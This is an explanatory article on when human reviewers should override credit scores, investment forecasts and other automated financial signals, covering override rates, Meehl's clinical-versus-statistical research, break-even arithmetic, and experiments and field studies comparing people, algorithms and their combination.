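# Human Overrides of Automated Signals in Financial Decisions

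## What do the system and the person each do in a financial decision?

Banks, investment funds and financial advisers use software that analyzes data about a borrower, a security or a payment and produces a score, a forecast or a warning. In many firms a person can still accept, change or reject the result. An override is that person's decision to reverse the system's recommendation or change its size or terms. Overrides occur in consumer lending, fund management, investment advice, the review of suspicious payments, and trading. Whether they help depends on the person as much as on the system. Psychologists were already debating the same problem in clinical and parole decisions when lenders still judged most applications by hand.

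### One application, from data to outcome

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a credit card. She and her figures are invented, but the steps come from *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners of card lenders. The FDIC insures deposits at US banks and supervises many of them. The chapter's text dates from March 2007.

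The bank takes the electrician's income, years in the trade and time at her present address from her form. It gets her debts and payment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on borrowers. A scorecard awards points for each fact and adds them up. Modellers usually build such a scorecard from at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants, looking for the facts that separate good accounts from bad. The electrician's total of 664 is the signal, meaning the system's output about one case.

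A score of this kind mostly ranks people. To turn it into a probability, the bank has to calibrate it by checking how borrowers with that score went on to perform. In the FDIC chapter's example, a bureau chart shows that 1 in 20 people with a certain score turn out badly, while the bank itself finds 5 in 20. Suppose that at this bank, 7 in 100 accounts with a score of 664 go bad.

The threshold is the value of the signal at which the recommended action changes. Lenders call it the cut-off score, and they set it by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. If a good account earns the bank $150 and a bad one costs it $2,850, nineteen good accounts cover the loss from one bad one, so the bank breaks even at the score where 5 accounts in 100 go bad. In this example, that score is 680. The electrician scores below it, so the system's recommendation, the action it proposes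 based on its signal, is to reject her.

A reviewer now opens the file and finds that two late payments belong to another customer with a similar name. He approves the card. Lenders call this a low-side override, which means approving an applicant whom the model would reject. A high-side override means rejecting an applicant whom the model would approve. According to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), this generally happens when damaging information about the applicant comes to light. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, also separates overrides that cancel a decision from those that only modify it, for example by lowering the credit limit.

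The underwriting chapter also sorts overrides by their grounds. The reviewer's decision about the electrician is an *informational* override because it rests on something the scoring process left out. A *policy* override follows a special rule that management has set for some type of application. An *intuitional* override relies on the reviewer's judgement instead of the model. Informational overrides draw on private information, meaning relevant knowledge available to the person but not to the model. Intuitional overrides may do so too, if the reviewer has noticed something real but can't put it into words. They may also have no basis, and the file will look much the same either way.

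Private information can be precise. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally, with content that does not depend on how it was collected. The electrician's faulty payment record and its correction are both hard information, but the model had only the faulty record. Soft information is difficult to code. An example is the impression she makes in an interview when she explains why her income dipped last year. A second interviewer might form a different impression.

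Then the bank waits for the outcome. A "positive" here is a prediction of trouble, so a false positive is an applicant whom the model marks as a bad risk but who would have repaid, and a false negative is one whom it passes but who defaults. Even a well-placed threshold produces many false positives. At a score of 664, 93 applicants in 100 would have repaid, but the bank rejects all 100 because the seven who would default cost too much. So if the electrician pays her bills, that alone is weak evidence of the reviewer's skill.

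When a loan officer rejects an applicant, the bank never learns how she would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for some decisions, here the approvals. Modellers have to make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, since lending to them just to find out would be expensive. Low-side overrides, where a person approves someone the system would reject, are therefore easier to check than high-side overrides, where a person rejects someone the system would approve.

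Banks count overrides in both directions. The low-side override rate is the share of applicants scoring below the cut-off whom the bank approves anyway, and the high-side rate is the share scoring above it whom the bank turns down. If 300 of 1,000 applicants score too low and reviewers approve 15 of them, the low-side rate is 5%. If reviewers also reject 14 of the other 700, the high-side rate is 2%. The FDIC wants lenders to use overrides with considerable caution when the scoring system predicts losses well, because it considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off.

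### Five ways to divide the work

The electrician's bank let a person look at her file, but it could have given the system and the person different roles. The effect of any such arrangement depends largely on what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Sets the rules in advance | The system's decision takes effect | A bank's software approves or declines card applications |
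| Automation with a human veto | Watches and may stop an action | The action goes ahead | A trading program sends orders while a trader can halt it |
| Recommendation with human final say | Accepts or changes each recommendation | Nothing takes effect | Software proposes a portfolio, and an adviser decides whether to put it to the client |
| Alerts that a person reviews | Investigates the cases that the system flags | The alert stays open, and unflagged cases pass | Monitoring software flags a run of cash deposits as possible money laundering |
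| Deferral of selected cases | Decides the cases that the system passes on | Those cases wait, and the system decides the rest | A bank sends card applications with middling scores to a reviewer |

A veto and a final say can look alike on an organisation chart because both let a person refuse, but they have different effects when that person is inattentive. An inattentive trader with a veto lets a bad order through, while an inattentive adviser with the final say holds up a good portfolio. If the adviser instead approves everything without reading it, the decision is in effect fully automated, even though the adviser still signs it.

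In alert review, the analyst sees only what the system has flagged, so she can dismiss false positives but has no chance to catch false negatives. Her workload depends on the precision of the alerts, which is the share that point to a real problem. If 10 of 200 alerts do, precision is 5%, and she will spend most of her week closing files on innocent customers.

Deferral is common practice in card lending. The FDIC reports that some banks replace the single cut-off with a band and send applicants whose scores fall inside it to a person. Others use two scores at once, such as one from the application form and one from the credit bureau. They accept applicants who pass both cut-offs and reject those who fail both. Applicants who pass only one fall into a grey area. In its manual, the FDIC advises banks to track losses for each combination in that area so that they can adjust the cut-offs later.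 A bank may well combine arrangements, with automatic decisions at both ends of the scale and a reviewer in the middle.

People can go wrong in opposite directions under any arrangement that gives them a part. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a wrong signal, or to miss a problem because no signal was given. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a system's advice although it is better than one's own judgement. (The evidence on both comes later.)

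### Strong signals and weak ones

How much a person can improve on a signal depends partly on how good the signal is, and default scores and stock forecasts differ greatly in quality.

Default scores rely on large numbers of similar cases. FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank consumers by the likelihood that they will fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. A large card lender can follow thousands of accounts over that period and check whether defaults rise as scores fall. According to the FDIC chapter, a scorecard could be considered antiquated on the day it goes into use, because it takes a long time to build and is based on old data. A model fitted in good years may perform badly in a recession, when people who are short of money may pay their secured debts first and their card debts last. A generic score will often still rank borrowers correctly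 but predict the wrong level of losses.

Return forecasts are much weaker. A forecast whose correlation with next month's return on a stock index is 0.1 explains only 1% of the variation in returns, the square of the correlation. If forecasts and returns both follow a normal distribution around zero, it gets the direction right about 53 times in 100. An investor could make money from such a forecast by using it often enough, but confirming that it works by counting correct calls would take roughly 1,000 independent months, or more than eighty years, with the usual margin of two standard errors. A test that also uses the size of each return needs about 400 months. Funds can gather evidence faster by forecasting many securities at once, though securities tend to move together and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones would.

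A market forecast can also become less useful as investors act on it. When enough of them buy the assets it favours, they push up prices and shrink the remaining gain. By contrast, a borrower's chance of default does not normally fall when a second bank learns to estimate it.

People can in principle add more where the signal is weak, since 99% of the variation is still unexplained. But much of that variation may be impossible for anyone to predict. And the user of a forecast that is wrong 47 times in 100 will constantly see failures that look, afterwards, like missed chances to override it.

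### Meehl and the broken leg

The systematic comparison of people with formulas began outside finance. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist who weighs the facts of a case in his head predicts better than an equation or a table. He was comparing ways of combining facts, whatever their source. Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that a skilled interviewer's rating can go into an equation like any other number, so weighing soft information does not have to be left to the person.

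The earliest study Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also judged the men. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

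A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin comes closer to the loan officer's situation. It compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had both of those numbers, further tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. Their predictions were roughly as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men, so the additional information, much of it soft, gave them no measurable advantage.

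By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the formula did as well as the clinicians or better in every one, although Meehl had mistakenly credited one to the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. In 64 studies the formula won by a margin large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. In another 64 the two were about level, and in 8 the person won. Grove and Meehl looked for something that the eight had in common and found nothing obvious. They attributed these results to chance and to the person having more information than the formula in most of the studies. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), covered 48 predictions. Of these,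 52% favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured clinical judgement, and the rest were comparable.

Most of these studies are not about finance, although the outcomes they cover include the failure of firms. Recht's explanation of the result helps in judging how far it applies to financial decisions. Anyone who must predict from recorded data alone has no basis for treating two people with the same data differently, so the best policy is to make whichever prediction scores best over everyone who shares those data. Past frequencies will reveal that prediction as long as the future resembles the past. Recht argues that once everybody agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the statistical rule wins almost by definition. The argument requires a short list of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Card lending meets these conditions well, but a fund manager's decision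 about how to position a portfolio after a change of government meets them much less well. In that decision, the past may also be a poor guide for both the formula and the manager.

The argument also assumes that the person sees nothing beyond the recorded data. Meehl gave an example in which the person does. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put the chance near zero. The electrician's misfiled late payments are a "broken leg" in this sense, a rare and decisive fact outside the formula.

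Meehl granted that people may be good at spotting such facts. He asked only that someone keep count of how the resulting predictions turn out, because people can also imagine a broken leg that isn't there. He also rejected the reply that sensible professionals use both methods. He and Grove wrote that when the equation favours an applicant to dental school and the admissions committee does not, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. A bank has a little more freedom because it can offer the electrician a smaller limit, but then someone has to settle the same disagreement to choose that limit.

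A bank wants complementarity, where the reviewer and the system together do better than either would alone. Comparing a clinician with a formula on the same cases does not directly measure this. A reviewer who changes three of every 100 recommendations might improve the results even if he would do much worse than the scorecard when deciding all 100 himself. It depends on whether he picks the right three, and on how often he must be right about them for the review to be worthwhile.

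## When can an override improve on a good model, and how would one know?

The electrician's reviewer has to be right often enough to make up for the good recommendations he overturns. Suppose for now that the decision is yes-or-no and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. An override corrects an error if the model is wrong and creates one if the model is right, so overrides help overall only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases he overrides.

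### The break-even rule

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 80 of its recommendations. If 50 of those 80 were wrong, the reviewer corrects 50 decisions and spoils 30, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If only 24 were wrong, the reviewer corrects 24 and spoils 56, and accuracy falls to 86.8%.

A reviewer who overrides a model on 80 files and catches 24 errors has some skill. If the model errs in one case in ten, picking 80 files at random would catch about 8. He still makes the results worse, because his other 56 overrides reverse correct decisions. To break even, he would have to catch 40 errors, which is five times the random rate. A better model makes this harder. If it is right 98% of the time, random picks catch errors 2% of the time, and the reviewer needs 25 times the random rate to break even. With a stock forecast that gets the direction wrong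 47% of the time, he has to do only slightly better than random, although possibly nobody can.

He can use the same rule to work out how much evidence he needs in a single case. Before he opens the file, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model's recommendation is right. By Bayes' rule, he should override only if what he finds is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the model is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg passes this test easily. Now suppose he gets an uneasy feeling about a third of the model's wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones. The feeling is informative, but it is only about 3.3 times as likely when the model is wrong. If he acted on it every time, he would correct 33 decisions in 1,000 and spoil 90.

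His evidence also has to be something the score doesn't already reflect. If he worries because the electrician moved house recently, his worry adds little information, because the scorecard already deducts points for a recent move.

On a yes-or-no question, someone who overrides a model whenever he disagrees with it is deciding every case himself. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, he is right 80% of the time on his own, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and he will be right in only 8 of those. He can still improve on the model, but he has to accept its answer in most disagreements and override it only in the few where he has unusually good reason to.

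Human review also costs money. If the bank pays $5 to have each of the 1,000 files read, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the 20 extra correct decisions cost $250 each, which may be more than they are worth.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

In lending the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let G be the gain when a borrower repays, L the loss when she defaults, and p her probability of default. Approving her earns (1 − p) × G − p × L on average, and rejecting her earns nothing, so the bank should approve only if

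p < G / (G + L).

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, the threshold is 10%. (The same formula gives the electrician's bank its 5%.)

The break-even rate for overrides now depends on their direction. Low-side overrides, which approve applicants the model would reject, pay only if fewer than 10% of those borrowers default, so the reviewer has to be right about more than nine in ten of them. A high-side override, which rejects applicants the model would approve, pays if more than 10% of them would have defaulted, so the reviewer can be wrong about most of them and still save the bank money. Suppose he departs from the model on 20 applicants, of whom 3 would default. If he rejects all 20, the bank avoids losses of 2,700 and gives up gains of 1,700, so it is 1,000 better off. If he approves all 20, the bank is 1,000 worse off. A manager who combines both directions into one "override success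 rate" will therefore misjudge which reviewers are helping the bank.

The strength of evidence he needs depends on how far the applicant is from the threshold. If the model gives her a 12% chance of default, a finding about 1.2 times as likely for a good payer as for a defaulter lowers that to the 10% threshold. If the model gives her 40%, the finding has to be six times as likely for a good payer. Modest private information can therefore justify an override near the threshold, but the stakes there are also small. Approving someone whose true default probability is 8% earns the bank 20 on average, a fifth of what it makes on a loan known to be good.

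All this assumes that the model's probabilities are right on average, which they may not be in a recession. If default rates have doubled at every score, an applicant to whom the model gives a 6% chance of default actually has a 12% chance. A reviewer who starts rejecting such applicants is right to do so, although he has learned nothing about any of them individually. The bank would do better to move the threshold for everyone, because overrides correct the error only for applicants whose files a worried reviewer happens to see.

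### How far to move a forecast

Many signals are numbers, and an override often changes the number without reversing a decision. For example, a bank's model may forecast next year's losses on a loan portfolio, while a credit manager has her own estimate. The bank must decide how far to move the model's forecast towards hers.

Let s_m be the typical size of the model's errors, s_h the typical size of the manager's, and r the correlation between the two. (The sizes are standard deviations, and neither forecast runs systematically high or low.) If the bank puts a weight w on the manager and 1 − w on the model, the variance of the combined forecast's error is

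w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h).

Suppose the model's errors have size 1, the manager's have size 1.5, and the correlation is 0.5. The formula gives her a weight of 0.25/1.75, or 14%, but even this ideal weight reduces error variance by only 3.6%. The weight is also easy to get wrong. At twice the best weight, about 29%, the gain disappears, and anything above that is worse than ignoring her. If the bank weights the two forecasts equally, error variance is 19% higher than with the model alone.

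The correlation matters as much as her accuracy. If her errors were still 1.5 but unrelated to the model's, the best weight on her forecast would be 31%, and error variance would fall by 31%. If she instead became as accurate as the model while the correlation stayed at 0.5, error variance would fall by 25%. So this bank would gain more from a mediocre forecaster who looks at different information than from a good one who looks at the same information. Once the correlation rises above s_m/s_h, here two thirds, the formula gives her forecast a negative weight, which means moving the final forecast away from hers. Few banks could estimate the correlation well enough to act on that, so the sensible weight is zero.

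A person's judgment and a model's forecast are correlated largely because they draw on the same information, and people tend to overlook this. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study a person who has private information and gets an AI recommendation but may combine the two imperfectly. In their model, a main factor in whether the AI helps is how much it adds to what the person already knows. They use the term *correlation neglect* for treating two overlapping signals as independent. A manager who makes this mistake sees a bad quarter in the accounts, sees it reflected again in the model's forecast, and counts it twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found correlation neglect even among radiologists.

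People may also misjudge s_h. In experiments on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, and that this came more from overconfidence in their own information than from distrust of the AI. In the example above, a manager who judges the model accurately but believes her own errors are just as small will give herself a weight of 50%, the compromise that raised error variance by 19%.

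### One weight for every case

The formula gives one weight for a whole group of cases, which makes sense only if the cases are alike. With private information they usually aren't. Suppose a bank's model predicts that each of its cash machines will need $100,000 next weekend, and a branch manager may change the figure. She has no information about most of the machines beyond what the model uses, but she has heard that there will be a street festival next to one of them. She correctly expects that machine to need $200,000. She also has a hunch that another machine will need $80,000, but it needs the $100,000 that the model predicted.

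If she gives her own forecast a weight of 30% everywhere, she loads $130,000 into the festival machine, which runs out, and $94,000 into the other, which runs a little short. No single weight works for both machines, because the best weight is 100% at the festival, where she has useful information, and zero at the other machine, where she has none.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) suspected that people give an algorithm's prediction a constant weight when averaging it with their own, whether or not they hold valuable private information in the case at hand. They call this habit *naïve advice weighting*. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards a constant weight, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

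In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, Snyder and colleagues found that people rely more on algorithms that outperform humans on average. But a person who trusts an algorithm the right amount on average can still trust it in the wrong cases.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told users which inputs the algorithm uses, which they call *feature transparency*. This doesn't require revealing how the algorithm combines those inputs, so it works even with a black box. Prediction error fell by 25%, probably because people can't tell whether their information is private unless they know what the model already has. If the branch manager learns that the model uses pay days and the weather but no calendar of local events, she knows to adjust its prediction for the festival but not for the rain.

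In a third experiment, the researchers tried to get participants to stop averaging and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Prediction error fell by 34%. Under this approach, the branch manager would start from the model's $100,000 instead of making her own forecast, add her estimate of the festival's effect, and leave the forecasts for the other machines unchanged.

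The participants were predicting demand in an online task, so the percentages will not carry over to loan officers or fund managers. But the arithmetic still implies a remedy that any bank can easily adopt, which is to give its reviewers a list of what goes into the score.

Another option is to let a formula decide how much weight the person's judgment gets. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* describes a method by Flicker for decisions about stock levels. The manager supplies a forecast, software corrects it for the manager's biases and turns it into a range of probable demand, and that range determines the order. In eight experiments, the method beat both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones. The manager's forecast becomes one more input, like the interviewer's rating in Grove and Meehl's example. But someone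 has to ask for each input in advance, and designers are unlikely to ask about street festivals until one has caused a cash machine to run out.

### What experiments say about people and AI together

Most of the evidence on whether people can do what these rules require comes from outside finance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply mainly to that arrangement.

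The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity. It did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). A bank that only compares how its staff do with and without the software will probably find that the software helps, and may never find out that the software would have done better without the staff. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with a favourable result on this comparison were more likely to be published.

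The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. Adding a person to an AI that was already better led to worse performance than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that produced both results with the same type of participant and the same screen layout.

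| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who judged hotel reviews made four more of the AI's answers per 100 wrong than they corrected, while those who classified birds corrected 17 more per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible explanation, from the forecast formula, is that people give their own judgment a constant weight, which does the most damage where their errors are largest.

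For a bank with a good scorecard, −0.54 is the more relevant of the two figures, since the studies that followed Meehl mostly found that the formula did as well as human judgment or better. It is still a poor guide to any particular bank, because almost 98% of the variation between the experiments' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. A person who looks at the same picture or reads the same review as the AI also has little private information, so experiments like the two in the table provide little evidence about broken legs. Most of the experiments scored answers by a single measure such as accuracy. As the researchers point out, it may make sense to keep a person who lowers average accuracy but catches rare and very expensive errors.

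Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer or state how confident it was, did not measurably improve the average performance of human-AI combinations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because participants had little chance to learn when to overrule the AI. In the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, the typical experiment gave people one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, and never told them whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with feedback on outcomes.

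When participants got feedback, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and when they did not, it did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Both uncertainty intervals include or touch zero, and the evidence that feedback matters is weak, at odds of about 2.4 to 1. The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI explained its answers. In those, g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if people can find out whether they should believe it. However, none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may also have differed in other ways.

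If this is true, it suggests that reviewers can learn, but financial firms are badly placed to benefit. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or late feedback obstructs learning, and a lender may wait two years to see whether a borrower defaults. A fund manager gets feedback sooner, but most of it is noise. Also, all 370 comparisons in the meta-analysis come from artificial settings rather than routine work.

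The experiments are also getting old. The search ended in June 2023, so the newest AI system in them is more than three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Even within the period studied, the results varied with the year of publication and the type of AI, and the table above would look different if someone repeated the tasks with current systems. The results could still depend on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. If they do, then as AI improves, a person with the final say will lower performance on more tasks, unless she brings information that the system lacks. That is an extrapolation that would have to be tested on current systems. Credit scorecards have changed much less than chatbots, so for lenders the age of the AI matters less than the artificial setting of the experiments.

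### Measuring what overrides are worth

A bank therefore has to measure its own overrides. The value of an override is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the recommendation had stood, and the bank sees only one of the two. How serious that is depends on the decision. In lending, there are four combinations:

| The model recommends | The reviewer decides | What the bank sees later |
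|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the customer repays |
| Approve | Reject (high-side override) | Nothing |
| Reject | Approve (low-side override) | Whether the customer repays |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |

For low-side overrides, the outcome of following the model is easy to work out. The bank would have made no loan and earned nothing, so these overrides are worth whatever profit the loans make. Comparing them with ordinary approvals, though tempting, can make profitable overrides look bad. With a break-even threshold of 10%, for example, the bank makes money on low-side loans that default at a rate of 8%, even if its other loans default at only 4%.

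However, the samples are usually small. If a reviewer approves 15 such applicants and 2 default, the true default rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the bank can't tell whether it is above or below the 10% threshold. If the true rate is 6%, the bank needs about 140 loans before the gap between that rate and the threshold reaches two standard errors.

High-side overrides are subject to the selective labels problem because the bank doesn't see whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. It can't use the model's probabilities in place of the missing outcomes, because the reviewer is claiming that the model is wrong about these applicants. Credit bureau records may show how some of them repaid another lender, but those were different loans on different terms, and outcomes are still missing for applicants whom every lender turned down.

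The bank can learn more by comparing reviewers, provided that it assigns files at random. If a stricter reviewer gets harder files, the comparison is uninformative. Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 applicants whom the model would approve. One reviewer rejects 20 of them, and 59 of the remaining 980 default. The stricter one rejects 60, and 49 of the remaining 940 default. He rejects 40 more applicants and has 10 fewer defaults. If the bank gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 900 on each default, it is 6,000 better off with him. The bank can make this comparison without lending to any rejected applicants. But chance alone could produce a difference of about 10 defaults between two groups of this size, so the bank would need more than four times as many files to take the difference seriously.

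The bank can get a more direct answer by taking a random sample of high-side overrides, approving those applicants anyway and seeing who repays. If 20% of them would default, each such loan loses the bank 100 on average. The bank needs about 64 loans to distinguish a 20% default rate from 10% with the same margin of two standard errors, so the test would cost around 6,400. That might be cheap for a large lender. The bank would have to leave out applicants whom a reviewer suspects of fraud, so it would learn nothing about those overrides.

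A firm can also randomise whether a person takes part at all. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Kesavan and colleagues ran a similar large experiment at an American chain that sells car parts. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the stock-ordering algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. One would expect larger gains where there is little sales history, because the model has little to learn from. The experiment also showed that forecast accuracy is not enough to judge the adjustments, since a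 slightly less accurate forecast can still lead to higher profit if its errors cost the firm less.

Selective labels affect the next model too. If reviewers keep rejecting a certain kind of applicant whom the model would approve, the bank collects no outcomes for those rejected. For that group, it will then train the next model on the applicants whom reviewers approved, who may well be the safest. The new model may therefore score the whole group too generously. If the bank later drops the reviewers because the new model looks so good, it may approve risky applicants whom they would have rejected.

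### Records for investors, and how long they take

Overrides are easier to evaluate in investing in one respect: a stock's price is public whether or not the fund bought it, so the fund can work out how the model would have done alone. To do this, it has to record each recommendation before anyone acts on it, along with the time, the price and the model version. It should also record delays and reductions in trade size, which are partial overrides.

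The comparison has to follow the model's whole sequence of trades. If a manager refuses to buy one stock, she has cash left over for another, and her later positions differ from those the model would have held. The model's paper trades also incur no commissions and don't move prices, so the comparison will unfairly favor the model unless the fund subtracts realistic trading costs from the model's returns.

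Where outcomes are visible whatever the person decides, such a record can show whether overrides help with far fewer cases than an experiment would need. The reviewer discussed earlier made 80 overrides in 1,000 cases, and 50 of them corrected model errors. Break-even would be 40, and 50 is a little over two standard errors above that, so the 1,000 cases are enough to suggest that he helps. If the firm had instead given him half of the cases and left the model alone with the rest, it would have needed about 1,600 cases in each half to detect the same rise in accuracy from 90% to 92%, because most cases involve no override and only add noise.

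The wait is far longer with investment returns. The usual measure is the information ratio, the average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that difference. For overrides, the benchmark is the model's own portfolio. Suppose a manager's overrides add 1 percentage point a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Her information ratio is 0.5, which most investors would be glad to have. The t-statistic, the number of standard errors between her average and zero, is the information ratio times the square root of the number of years. She needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach the customary threshold of 2.

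| Information ratio of the overrides | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 100 |

Measuring her returns every day doesn't shorten the time needed, because it only divides the same record into smaller pieces. Even after 16 years, luck will put her score below 2 about half the time. She needs 36 years for a roughly five-in-six chance of scoring above 2. The model will probably have changed several times by then, so the record compares her with a series of different systems. Meanwhile, a firm with 40 managers whose overrides are worthless should expect about one of them to score above 2 by luck, and it will be tempted to promote that manager.

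Overrides, like forecasts, are easier to evaluate when there are many of them. A manager who overrides the model on 200 separate stocks a year gives her firm more evidence about her judgment than one who cuts the whole portfolio's risk twice a decade, even if the second manager's decisions matter more.

A bank can test some overrides long before it knows the outcome. If the reviewer wrote that two late payments on the electrician's file belonged to another customer, the bank can check that in a day. It can also go through a year's worth of such notes and count how many of the stated facts were true, and how many the model already had. This identifies overrides based on false or redundant facts, though it doesn't prove that the others made money. If the reviewer wrote only that the applicant seemed reliable, the bank has to wait for the repayments.

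## Do loan officers improve on credit models?

Credit models usually outperform loan officers when researchers compare the two. These comparisons don't establish whether officers should be able to override the models, and fewer studies examine lenders where people adjust a model's proposals. In those studies, the outcome depends a good deal on whether officers have information the model lacks and on what their employers reward.

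### Officers against models

In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched an algorithm that could replace its underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or the algorithm, with equal odds. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

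In results that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%, and the algorithm's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable. The algorithm's default rate was also 1.6 points lower. The algorithm charged about 0.44 points more interest, so some of its extra profit came from higher prices. But a higher rate doesn't make borrowers more likely to repay, so the lower default rate suggests that the algorithm was also better at distinguishing borrowers who would repay from those who wouldn't.

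Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. *Rise of the Machines* found that the underwriters' results fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The researchers measured a loan's complexity by the expected error in predicting whether it will default. Among borrowers with both a low credit score and heavy debts relative to their income, the algorithm's lead in profitability was about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for everyone else.

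These underwriters don't seem to have had much extra information to look at, which may be why their ability to examine an unusual file more closely didn't lead to the opposite result. In their supplement, Jansen and colleagues explain that the lender gave its underwriters guidelines on how to value risk factors such as a credit score or an income, so the underwriters were largely doing the algorithm's task by hand.

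Some of the gap reflects underwriters' motives more than their skill. Lenders compete for the dealers' loans in auctions, and an underwriter who wants to win has to offer attractive terms. This lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk customer borrowed more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that line, where underwriters could still bid competitively, they lent at especially low rates to borrowers with lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies. After 36 months, the algorithm's default rate just below the line was 8 percentage points lower than theirs, and its profit advantage had widened to 27.9%. The underwriters may have understood the risk and taken it to win the deal.

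The experiment compares profit per loan, but the lender's total profit also depends on how many loans it makes. Random assignment makes the two groups of applications alike, but cheaper bids may win more auctions. If the underwriters had won about a tenth more loans than the algorithm, total profits would have been roughly equal. The software also dates from 2013, and a current system might well do better.

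The experiment does not test what happens when a person can see the algorithm's answer and change it. It also does not separate how the underwriters interpreted the recorded facts from anything else they noticed. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tried to separate the two, using more than 30,000 loans made by a Chinese small-business lender between 2011 and 2015. The lender charged everyone about the same interest rate, so an officer who approved a borrower mainly had to choose the size of the loan. Officers saw 70 recorded facts about each borrower, and could also look at photographs of the business and phone the owner, relatives or co-workers.

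Liu first trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment from the recorded facts. In the rest of the data, he reassigned the loan sizes that officers had approved each month, giving the largest loans to the borrowers with the best predicted repayment. The lender would have lent almost exactly the same total to the same people, but he estimated that its profit would have been at least 38% higher.

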